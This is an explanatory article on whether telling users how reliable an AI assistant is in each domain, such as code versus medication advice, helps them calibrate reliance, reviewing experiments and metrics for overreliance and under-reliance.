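# Domain-specific capability disclosure: can telling people where an AI is reliable calibrate their reliance on its advice?

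## What is domain-specific capability disclosure?

Domain-specific capability disclosure is the practice of telling the users of an AI system how reliable it is in each subject or type of task. A domain can be as broad as medicine or as narrow as checking whether two drugs can safely be taken together. The practice matters most for general-purpose assistants built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. These assistants take questions about code, illness, contracts and marriages in a single chat window, and their tone hardly changes from one subject to the next.

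Suppose a woman who runs a small online shop asks an AI assistant to fix the script that calculates her shipping costs. The assistant rewrites part of it and runs the shop's automated tests, which all pass. She places a trial order and the total is right. She then asks the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a week for back pain, given that she takes a blood-pressure tablet and a diuretic (water tablet) every day. The answer comes just as quickly and sounds just as confident, but she has no similar way to test it.

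Her question is serious. Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) studied the Japanese insurance claims of 92,880 patients who had suffered acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The risk was greatest while patients were taking such a painkiller together with a diuretic. Among people already on such a painkiller and a common type of blood-pressure drug, adding a "loop" diuretic was associated with a rate of injury 13.6 times as high, and adding a thiazide with a rate 1.4 times as high. The patients were mostly old (their median age was 79) and on prescribed courses, so the shop owner's risk may be much smaller, but she cannot work that out. If the assistant wrongly tells her that a week is fine, no error message will appear, and her back may even feel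 better.

Such mistakes are hard to spot from the advice alone. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* (2026), a test of chatbots on questions from people living with HIV, one chatbot advised leaving two hours between an HIV drug and an antacid where clinical guidelines require four. Nothing else in the sentence would have shown that the number was wrong. The shop owner would have the same problem in a legal dispute. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, includes a quarrel over performance pay in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for covering the facts and zero for resolving the legal issues. It followed the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. To the client, the interview would have looked thorough.

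Experience may not teach her the difference either. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people learned to tell reliable AI advisers from unreliable ones only when they were shown the right answers.

### Why competence differs by domain

The tests that reassured the shop owner also help explain why her assistant is good at code. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, a program can run the tests and score thousands of attempts quickly. For mathematics, it can compare the final answer with the known one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), offers the rule of thumb that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional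 to how verifiable the task is. He contrasts such tasks with proposing a diet, which anyone can do in a sentence but which would take years to check. Verifiability affects testing too. Developers can measure coding ability cheaply and often, but measuring the quality of health advice is slow and requires experts.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a controlled test of a version of the idea on small models. Training one model on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised its score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.8 and on a coding test from 58.5 to 82.9. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares open-ended replies, rose from 4.3 to 29.9. Training it on ordinary chat requests instead raised that win rate to 61.2 and improved mathematics and code nearly as much. So the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks depends on how developers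 train a model, and they can narrow it. But the chat training relied on a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. People can prefer a wrong answer about ibuprofen, so a higher win rate on AlpacaEval does not establish that medical answers have become more accurate.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between frontier AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid, and on open-ended ones. Their example is AI research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. AI research differs from medicine and law, but the cause they point to, the difficulty of checking success, also applies in those fields.

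Models show the same unevenness across subjects, though they change quickly and any score is soon out of date. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's models, without access to search, on 6,000 factual questions in six domains, including software engineering, law and health. Models from three different laboratories shared the lead across the six domains, so the best model for one subject was not always the best for another. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3.5 scored 0.72 on commonsense questions, 0.68 on science and 0.25 on medicine, on a scale that credits a model both for correct answers and for declining unanswerable questions.

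An AI's reliability depends on the task as well as the subject. In medicine and law, models can do well on exams with answer keys and still do badly at the work those exams stand for. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) evaluates 15 models. The leading ones answered closed questions well, but no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness in free-text legal analysis, and how fluent and relevant an answer looked did not indicate whether it was correct. A single rating for "law" would hide the difference between answering closed questions and analysing a legal problem, which matters most to somebody with a dispute.

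### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Reliance is whether a person follows or rejects AI advice, as when the shop owner decides whether to take the ibuprofen. Trust is an attitude, her expectation that the assistant will help her when she is uncertain and has something to lose. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, and the standard source for it is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, and the shop owner may follow the assistant's advice despite her doubts because the pharmacy is shut.

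Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See, who use the older terms misuse and disuse, give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that both errors are matters of behaviour, because a person can feel sceptical and still do as the machine suggests.

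Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. If the shop owner expects nine in ten of the assistant's medication answers to be right, but six in ten are, she overtrusts it. If she expects three in ten to be right, she distrusts it, in Lee and See's sense.

Resolution is how much a user's trust changes when an AI's capability changes. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on code and 60% of the time on medicines, and a user's confidence in it falls from 95% to 90% when she switches from code to medicines. Her confidence fell, as it should, but by only 5 percentage points when accuracy fell by 35.

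Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust applies to a particular part of a system. A user whose trust has high functional specificity has one level of trust in an assistant's code and another in its medical advice, while a user whose trust has low functional specificity has a single level of trust in the assistant as a whole. Trust can also be specific in time, as when a user trusts the assistant less while it has no web connection and has to answer from memory.

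Specificity is hardest to achieve with a general-purpose assistant, because a person's trust can match its overall accuracy and still be wrong in every domain. For example, if half of the shop owner's questions concern code, where 95% of answers are right, and half concern medicines, where 55% are, then a uniform trust of 75% matches the average but is too low for code and too high for medicines. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the versatility of these models can foster an "illusion of universal competence". The successful code repair may add to this illusion if it makes her trust the assistant more on medicines too.

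### What the shop owner would see

Developers can try to help her tell the two domains apart with a per-domain reliability label, expressions of uncertainty that differ by domain, or an out-of-scope warning. The table shows how each might look on her screen, next to a general disclaimer that is the same for every question. The wording and figures are invented.

| Measure | After the code repair | After the ibuprofen question |
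|---|---|---|
| Per-domain reliability label | "Coding: 94% of answers correct in testing." | "Combining medicines: 68% of answers correct in testing." |
| Uncertainty that differs by domain | "This fixes the error. All 40 tests pass." | "Probably not, but I am only about 60% sure. The risk depends on which water tablet you take." |
| Out-of-scope warning | No notice | "This assistant has not been validated for advice on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." |
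| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |

The reliability label is based on earlier tests and is the same for every question of its type. The shop owner can see how often the AI answers drug questions correctly, but not whether the answer in front of her is correct. The system also has to put her question in the right category to show the right figure.

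Expressed uncertainty is the doubt a model states when it answers, in words such as "probably" or as a number, so it can differ between two questions about medicines. Its value depends on model calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model puts 90% on both its code and its drug advice, the shop owner can't tell from the number which is more reliable. Models also don't reliably volunteer their doubts. In *LexPilot* (2026), which deals with legal questions from laypeople in China, models rarely pointed out that a question lacked a fact they needed, and often gave generic advice or predicted the verdict anyway. The shop owner's ibuprofen question also lacks a needed fact, because she never named her water tablet.

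The out-of-scope warning needs a list of the system's validated competence (the tasks on which someone has tested it and found it good enough for a stated use) and a way to detect when a question falls outside that list. A low reliability label, such as 68%, is evidence of weakness, whereas the warning may mean only that nobody has tested the system on that kind of question. An assistant might be excellent on drug combinations and still carry the warning, in which case a user who heeded it would reject good advice.

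The general disclaimer doesn't distinguish between domains. If the shop owner follows it to the letter, she will recheck code that has already passed forty tests, and if she ignores it, nothing changes. She might reasonably decide that her kidneys are more "important" than her shipping costs and check only the drug answer. But she would be choosing by what is at stake, because she doesn't know where the assistant is weak. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment, in which one condition was a permanent disclaimer, as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

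### The double test

A measure works if it makes people less likely to follow wrong advice without making them less likely to follow right advice. If the assistant correctly tells the shop owner to avoid ibuprofen, but the warning beneath the answer persuades her to disregard that advice and take the tablets, the warning has done harm. A notice that lowers reliance on right and wrong advice alike produces blanket distrust, which any sufficiently alarming message could do.

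Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured reliance in a way relevant to this test. The paper defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Trust questionnaires do not measure this ability because they record attitudes. Rates of agreement with the AI do not measure it either, because someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system will do well without telling correct advice from incorrect.

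An increase or decrease in reliance is therefore not a benefit in itself. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), two ways of making an AI's advice more transparent led people to follow it more. The AI was more likely to be right than the average participant. If the participants had been more reliable than the AI, the same shift could have made their decisions worse.

An experiment that records only whether people accept or reject advice counts rejecting a right answer as a loss. In real life, the shop owner could reject the answer and call a pharmacist, who would tell her the same thing, so she would lose only the time it took to call.

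The test also works only if someone can judge whether the advice is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that research on overreliance has focused on domains with clear criteria, and that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask a model about life choices or ethical judgements. If the shop owner next asks whether to leave her husband, nobody can calculate either error, and it is unclear what a reliability label for that domain would measure.

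## How can calibrated reliance be told apart from blanket distrust?

To apply the double test, researchers need to know which advice is wrong and what each person would have answered without it. They can rarely learn either from ordinary chat logs, so most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, which psychologists first used to study how people take advice from each other.

### The usual experiment

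One test has participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asking 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer and got no feedback during the main task.

The AI in that experiment was about 86% accurate, so 16 reviews would contain only about two wrong predictions, too few to show how somebody handles bad advice. The researchers therefore chose eight reviews that the AI got right and eight that it got wrong. Jones and colleagues instead controlled the error rate by prompting a chatbot to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

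When researchers plant errors, participants see an AI much worse than the real one, so the results show how people react to wrong advice but not how often it would mislead them in daily life. This mismatch would be a bigger problem in a test of reliability labels. If an AI is labeled 86% reliable but half its advice is wrong, participants who believe the label will do worse for believing it. The error rate in each domain therefore has to roughly match its label.

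Participants give a first answer before seeing the advice because people often agree with the AI anyway. If a participant already thinks a review is fake and the AI agrees, her final answer of "fake" doesn't show whether the advice influenced her. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions have no such first step. People may also cling to an answer they have already given. The shop owner asked about ibuprofen because she had no answer of her own, so she may be easier to sway than the participants in these experiments.

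### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Asking people how much they trust the AI is easier than measuring their behaviour, but their answers predict that behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its recommendations more often, but their reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. A trust questionnaire can also make a failed intervention look successful. In one experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a message lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of its misinformation on their reasoning.

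An agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's, at least measures behaviour, but the same rate can accompany very different accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a yes/no task in which the AI is right on seven questions out of ten and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations, an agreement rate of 70%. She gets all ten questions right if she follows the seven correct recommendations, but only four if she follows all three wrong ones and four of the correct ones.

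Final accuracy can hide the same difference. In another of their hypothetical cases, two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow the AI less often (30% of the time instead of 50%) but choose well which recommendations to follow. With the other, they follow it 90% of the time and wrongly reject the other 10% of its recommendations.

### Overreliance, under-reliance and the gap

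The remedy is to count right and wrong advice separately:

Overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Someone who follows 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has a gap of 40 percentage points between the two rates. The gap is zero for someone who follows both at the same rate, whether that rate is 95% or 5%. Blanket distrust lowers both rates equally, so the gap doesn't change.

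Overreliance percentages are comparable only if they have the same denominator, and studies do not all use the same one. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the cases of overreliance by all the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, including those where the AI was right. The resulting percentage falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if people are just as likely to accept each one.

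A score that merges the two errors can't distinguish calibrated reliance from a general increase in reliance, because following the AI a little more across the board raises the score whenever most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

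The gap isn't perfect either. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong (written d′) from a general tendency to accept or reject advice (written c). If z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

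c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

A positive c means a general reluctance to take advice. Suppose a warning moves someone from following 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice to following 65% and 35%. The gap between the two rates grows from 20 points to 30, but d′ stays at about 0.8. In this model, the person has become more cautious but no better at spotting errors. A careful study would report d′ as well as the gap.

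Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its right advice 34% of the time and its wrong advice 20% of the time. Those averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. At those rates, people lost about 14 correct answers in every 100 cases by rejecting right advice and about 3 by following wrong advice. A warning that only made them more cautious would have reduced the smaller loss but increased the larger one. This pattern may not hold for chat assistants, since Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model swayed people far more than a hint that only gave the answer.

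### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues make fuller use of the first answer. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept her own right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

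Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who never follows it scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. Only a person who can tell when the AI is right scores close to 1 on both.

RSR and RAIR need to be read together. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw the AI's predictions without explanations had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. This means that they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, and a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time. They hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, and mostly kept their own answers. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but blanket distrust would produce much the same result.

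Both RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the shop owner already believed that ibuprofen was safe for her and the assistant wrongly confirmed it, neither measure would count the case. The plain overreliance formula would, although the advice did not change her mind. A study of warnings probably should count it, because a good warning might have sent her to a pharmacist.

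### A benchmark from decision theory

None of these measures shows how well a person could have done. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use as a benchmark the expected score of a perfectly rational person who sees the question, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The baseline is the score of someone who must commit to either always following the AI or always following the human. The difference between the two scores is the most that choosing between the human and the AI case by case could add.

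People fall short of the benchmark in two ways. They may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or they may follow it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational person would score if she had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the participants did. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and that score, and discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the participants' actual score. They express both losses as fractions of the distance between baseline and benchmark.

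The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original paper suggested that explanations had made people overrely. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning would not fix.

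### A worked example with two domains

Suppose a user asks 100 questions in domain A, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 100 in domain B, where it is right 50% of the time. Alone, she would be right 60% of the time in either. When she doesn't follow the AI, she gives the answer she would have given without it. Her accuracy in each domain is then:

Final accuracy = share followed × AI's accuracy + share not followed × her own accuracy

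If she follows the AI on 80% of questions in both A and B, she gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of answers right in A and 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% in B, or 68% overall. The table compares this with three other patterns. The AI gives 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones across A and B, and 50 of the wrong ones are in B.

| Share of advice followed | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Gap (points) | Final accuracy |
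|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% everywhere | 80% | 20% | 0 | 68% |
| 50% everywhere, after a general warning | 50% | 50% | 0 | 65% |
| 90% in A, 30% in B | 40% | 31% | 29 | 72% |
| 100% in A, none in B | 17% | 36% | 48 | 75% |

The general warning cuts overreliance from 80% to 50%, which would look like a success in a study that measured nothing else. But accuracy falls to 65%, because the user now relies less on an AI that is more accurate than she is on average (70% against 60%). Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for yes/no decisions. If people can't tell right advice from wrong and the AI is more accurate than chance, expected accuracy falls linearly as they follow it less.

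When she follows 90% of the advice in A and 30% in B, overreliance drops further, to 40%, and accuracy rises to 72%. The improvement comes mainly from following the AI more often in A than in B. She takes its advice on 120 of the 200 questions, and her accuracy would have been 66% if she had split those 120 evenly between the two domains.

Guo and colleagues' split shows this more clearly when applied to all 200 questions, assuming that the user has only the domain to go on. The best possible score is then 75%, from following the AI on all 100 questions in A and none in B. A user who follows half the advice in each domain also follows it on 100 questions. The warning has produced exactly the right amount of reliance, but she still scores 10 points below the best possible, and the whole gap is discrimination loss.

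The arithmetic assumes that the user's own answers are 60% accurate both on questions where she follows the advice and on questions where she rejects it. Real people may well reject advice more often when they know the answer, so their own answers would be more than 60% accurate on the questions where they reject it. If the general warning made her selective in this way, and she got more than 66% of those questions right, her accuracy would rise above the original 68%, provided the AI was still right on 70% of the advice she followed. But the questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for her. An experiment has to measure her accuracy on the questions where she rejects the advice, and the first answer makes this possible.

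### What a domain label cannot do

The user follows 90% of the AI's advice in domain A and 30% in domain B, whether the advice is right or wrong. The whole 29-point gap therefore comes from the difference between the domains. The label doesn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones within B, so she rejects 35 of the AI's 50 right answers there, and under-reliance across both domains rises from 20% to 31%.

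Even this improvement strictly fails the double test, because she now rejects more right advice than before. It still helps her, because she gets five more questions right. Compared with following 80% of the advice everywhere, she rejects the AI's advice on 50 more questions in B. Following it on those questions would have given her 25 right answers, and she gets 30 right by herself. Whether the trade is worthwhile in general depends on how good the person is alone and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

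Schemmer and colleagues note that if people can't detect an AI's individual errors, they should always follow it where it is better than they are and never where it is worse. This crude rule is the best use of a label, and the last row of the table shows it, with the user rejecting all 50 of the AI's right answers in B. A label for the whole of B can get her to 75% at most, whereas she would reach 88% if she could recognise every wrong answer and use her own instead.

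Narrower labels would help. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on 50 of the questions in B and 10% of the time on the other 50. With a label for each half, she could reach 82.5% accuracy overall. But each narrower label needs its own test results and still describes a group of questions. To tell right answers from wrong ones within a group, she needs something that varies from answer to answer, such as the AI's stated uncertainty or her own knowledge.

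Testing a domain label requires at least two domains in which the AI's accuracy differs, with results reported separately for each. Researchers who tested only domain B would see the share of advice that participants follow fall from 80% to 30%, for right and wrong advice alike, and would report blanket distrust. If they tested only domain A, they would see slightly more trust in all advice.

### What studies measure

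Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report final accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR, 8 underreliance and 8 agreement rates. Twenty also include subjective ratings such as trust or confidence.

The uneven measurement of overreliance and under-reliance matters most for judging warnings. The review lists four studies that measured overreliance but neither under-reliance nor RAIR, so they have no direct count of the correct advice that people rejected. Final accuracy can reveal part of the damage, but it can also be higher for someone who follows everything. In the example, that person would score 70%, more than the user who followed 80% of the advice, despite an overreliance of 100%.

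The studies also cover a narrow range of participants and tasks. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Nearly all the metrics assume that advice is either right or wrong and that a person either takes it or doesn't. Generative AI's output often has no single correct version, and Raees and Papangelis describe measures for it as highly underexplored. An assistant might correctly tell the shop owner to avoid ibuprofen but recommend an unsuitable alternative, and she might follow only one of those recommendations.

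## Do people adjust their trust by domain without being told?

Reliability labels would add little if people could work out for themselves where an AI is strong or weak. The shop owner has some evidence, because she watched her assistant repair a script. To use that evidence well, she has to judge how well the assistant's success with code predicts its reliability on medicines, then revise her opinion as she sees more answers. Researchers have tested how well people do both.

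### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a single answer. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change her estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change in the estimate.

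That could mean people judge each domain separately, as specific trust requires. But a single answer is weak evidence about any domain, so people may instead have seen too little reason to change their estimates.

People were more likely to change their beliefs about an AI after a wrong answer than after a right one. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes, and for random pairs of questions it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. If an AI correctly answers an easy question about colour, people are unlikely to conclude that it can handle complex chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to make them doubt its chemistry.

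Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) found a similar asymmetry with machines that people could watch. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, they showed 32 people a household robot or a simulated self-driving car that either succeeded at two tasks or failed at two. People who saw the car succeed at a hard manoeuvre largely trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy manoeuvre carried over less well to harder ones. On a seven-point scale, trust in the household robot differed by only 0.28 points between the task people had watched and another of the same type, against 1.78 points for a task of a different type. Watching the robot still slightly shifted trust in the other type of task. The participants had sorted the tasks into types beforehand, which may have encouraged them to keep the types apart, and people using a chat window get no such reminder.

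Inferring success on easy tasks from success on hard ones works fairly well for human experts, but it can fail badly for language models. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which Meta's Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic, and solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. The shop owner could likewise become more confident in the AI's advice on tablets after it repairs a script, if the repair looks harder to her than a question that pharmacists answer every day.

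Vafa and colleagues also compared people's predicted expectations with the results of eight models. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely to be right than wrong, expectations matched GPT-4's results best. For a user who demands 99% confidence, as she might for medical advice, they matched GPT-4's results worst, which Vafa and colleagues attribute to larger models inspiring false confidence. But the eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, too close for the ranking to mean much. All eight models are now obsolete, and the survey measured people's beliefs after one answer, not whether they followed advice.

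### One assistant, three tasks

People might learn more from using one assistant for longer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work through three tasks with the same simulated AI: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions.

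Each task had ten questions, for 7,200 in all, and the tasks came in random order. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

Participants carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next, or 4.3 points in a simpler regression. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, because the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the others. But participants could not know that, and some carry-over is reasonable for real systems, since the same training often improves a model in several domains.

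It is also unclear how much of the 3 to 4 points comes from experience. People who are optimistic about AI will report high beliefs at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if experience had no effect on them. In this experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation began tasks with beliefs 8.4 points higher.

An analysis in the paper's appendix removes such differences by comparing each person only with herself. The carry-over then shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10 and is not statistically significant. This estimate is probably too low, because someone who starts her second task unusually hopeful tends to finish it hopeful too, which pushes the figure down when the analysis compares her second task with her third.

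The random order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence. People began a task with beliefs about the AI that were roughly 5 points higher if it had been right 90% of the time on the previous task than if it had been right 30% of the time. Experience in one domain therefore affected beliefs in another, but weakly. Much of what people carried from task to task was probably their general opinion of AI.

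That opinion varied little by domain. Among people who ended the previous task with the same belief, starting beliefs for travel planning and picture questions were both within three points of the starting belief for grammar, although the AI's real accuracy differed by up to 60 points. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust therefore had almost no functional specificity when they first had to decide whether to rely on the AI, before they had seen any answers.

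### How fast beliefs should move

Ten questions with the correct answers might have put this right, if people had learned from them efficiently. To find out, Biswas and colleagues compared participants with a standard statistical model, the Beta-Binomial. It treats a belief about accuracy as if it came from a number of past answers, some right and some wrong. Somebody who thinks the AI is 70% accurate might hold that belief as firmly as if she had seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. If she now sees another right answer, her belief should rise to 8 out of 11, or 73%. If she sees a wrong one, it should fall to 7 out of 11, or 64%. In general:

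Change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the number of imagined past answers (ten in the example), and t is the number of real answers seen so far, including the latest. A larger n₀ means a person holds her opinion more firmly, so each new answer should move it less.

Under the formula, it can also be reasonable for errors to count for more than successes, because a wrong answer is more surprising to someone who thinks the AI is usually right. In the example, a wrong answer moves her belief by 6 points and a right answer moves it by 3.

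Since n₀ differs from person to person, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and answers 73% and 64% has an n₀ of 10, while someone who also starts at 70% but answers 85% and 35% has an n₀ of 1 and should change her mind quickly.

Participants' actual beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required (0.52 of the benchmark step). That estimate uses the 3,430 updates for which participants had answered the two hypothetical questions coherently. Looser rules that admitted up to 6,560 updates gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.49. Because the benchmark comes from participants' own answers, they moved about half as far as they had implied they would. Part of the shortfall may come from those answers, since people can misjudge how they will react, and errors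 in n₀ would tend to lower the estimate.

Suppose the person in the example does the grammar task, where the AI gets three out of ten questions right. Even if she updated perfectly after seeing all ten correct answers, she would estimate the AI's accuracy at 50%, because her original opinion still counts for as much as the ten new answers. If she moved half as far, her estimate would be about 60%, twice the AI's real accuracy.

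### When people hand over the task

People's beliefs about an AI influence whether they rely on it. In the experiment, when people's belief about the AI was 10 points higher before a question, the odds that they let it answer were about 20% higher. Among people with the same belief about the AI, 10 more points of self-confidence went with odds about 14% lower. The shop owner would be following roughly this pattern if she checked a marketing email herself but left the drug question to the assistant because she knew nothing about drugs. Her lack of knowledge would make her rely on the AI more, whether or not its answer was likely to be better than hers.

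Participants handed over more questions on the tasks where the AI was stronger. At the same stated belief, the odds of letting it answer were more than twice as high for travel planning as for grammar, and more than three times as high for picture questions. Participants could have been sensibly adjusting to the AI's accuracy in each domain, or they could have felt able to do grammar alone. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the AI was always weak at grammar and always strong on pictures. Biswas and colleagues note that the tasks were not equally difficult and that grammar may have felt more manageable.

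### Learning without the right answers

The participants in that experiment learned slowly, even though they saw the correct answer after every question. Jones and colleagues tested people who did not get this feedback. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, which in most of the experiments was always a language model. To establish a track record, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often people adopted its answer.

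| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI advisers | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People relied more on an adviser with a good record when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had always been right. In the third experiment, the difference between 48% and 38% was in the opposite direction from the one expected, but it was not statistically significant.

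Experiment 3 is the strongest test, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and used a last question that each person had already answered correctly and with great confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer on that question, so every percentage in those two rows is overreliance. The worst figure, 67%, is the share of people who gave up their correct answer after watching the adviser get four questions right. They had learned from the feedback how good the adviser was on average, but not how to notice when it was wrong.

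Trust in the AI also started high. In Experiment 4, when people disagreed with an AI adviser in their first conversation, before the adviser had a record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. For an adviser that was right half the time, it ended at 55%. Visible mistakes therefore reduced reliance much more than good performance increased it. If people can't see the mistakes, their reliance stays at its starting level.

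In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, participants rated the adviser that had always been right as making fewer mistakes than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed all three about equally. Knowledge of the subject helped more, though people who ask about a subject because they know nothing about it don't have this protection. Across the four experiments, people who started with the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were. The researchers' model predicts that the AI would mislead 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

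The experiments have limits as evidence about everyday use. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people of assigned answers, including false ones, which ordinary assistants are not told to do. Most participants were students, and each participant had only five conversations.

### Why feedback is usually missing

Jones and colleagues argue that people rarely get prompt, unambiguous feedback in real life. People mostly ask AI about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to spot its errors. Evidence of whether the advice was right may come late, be hard to interpret, or never come.

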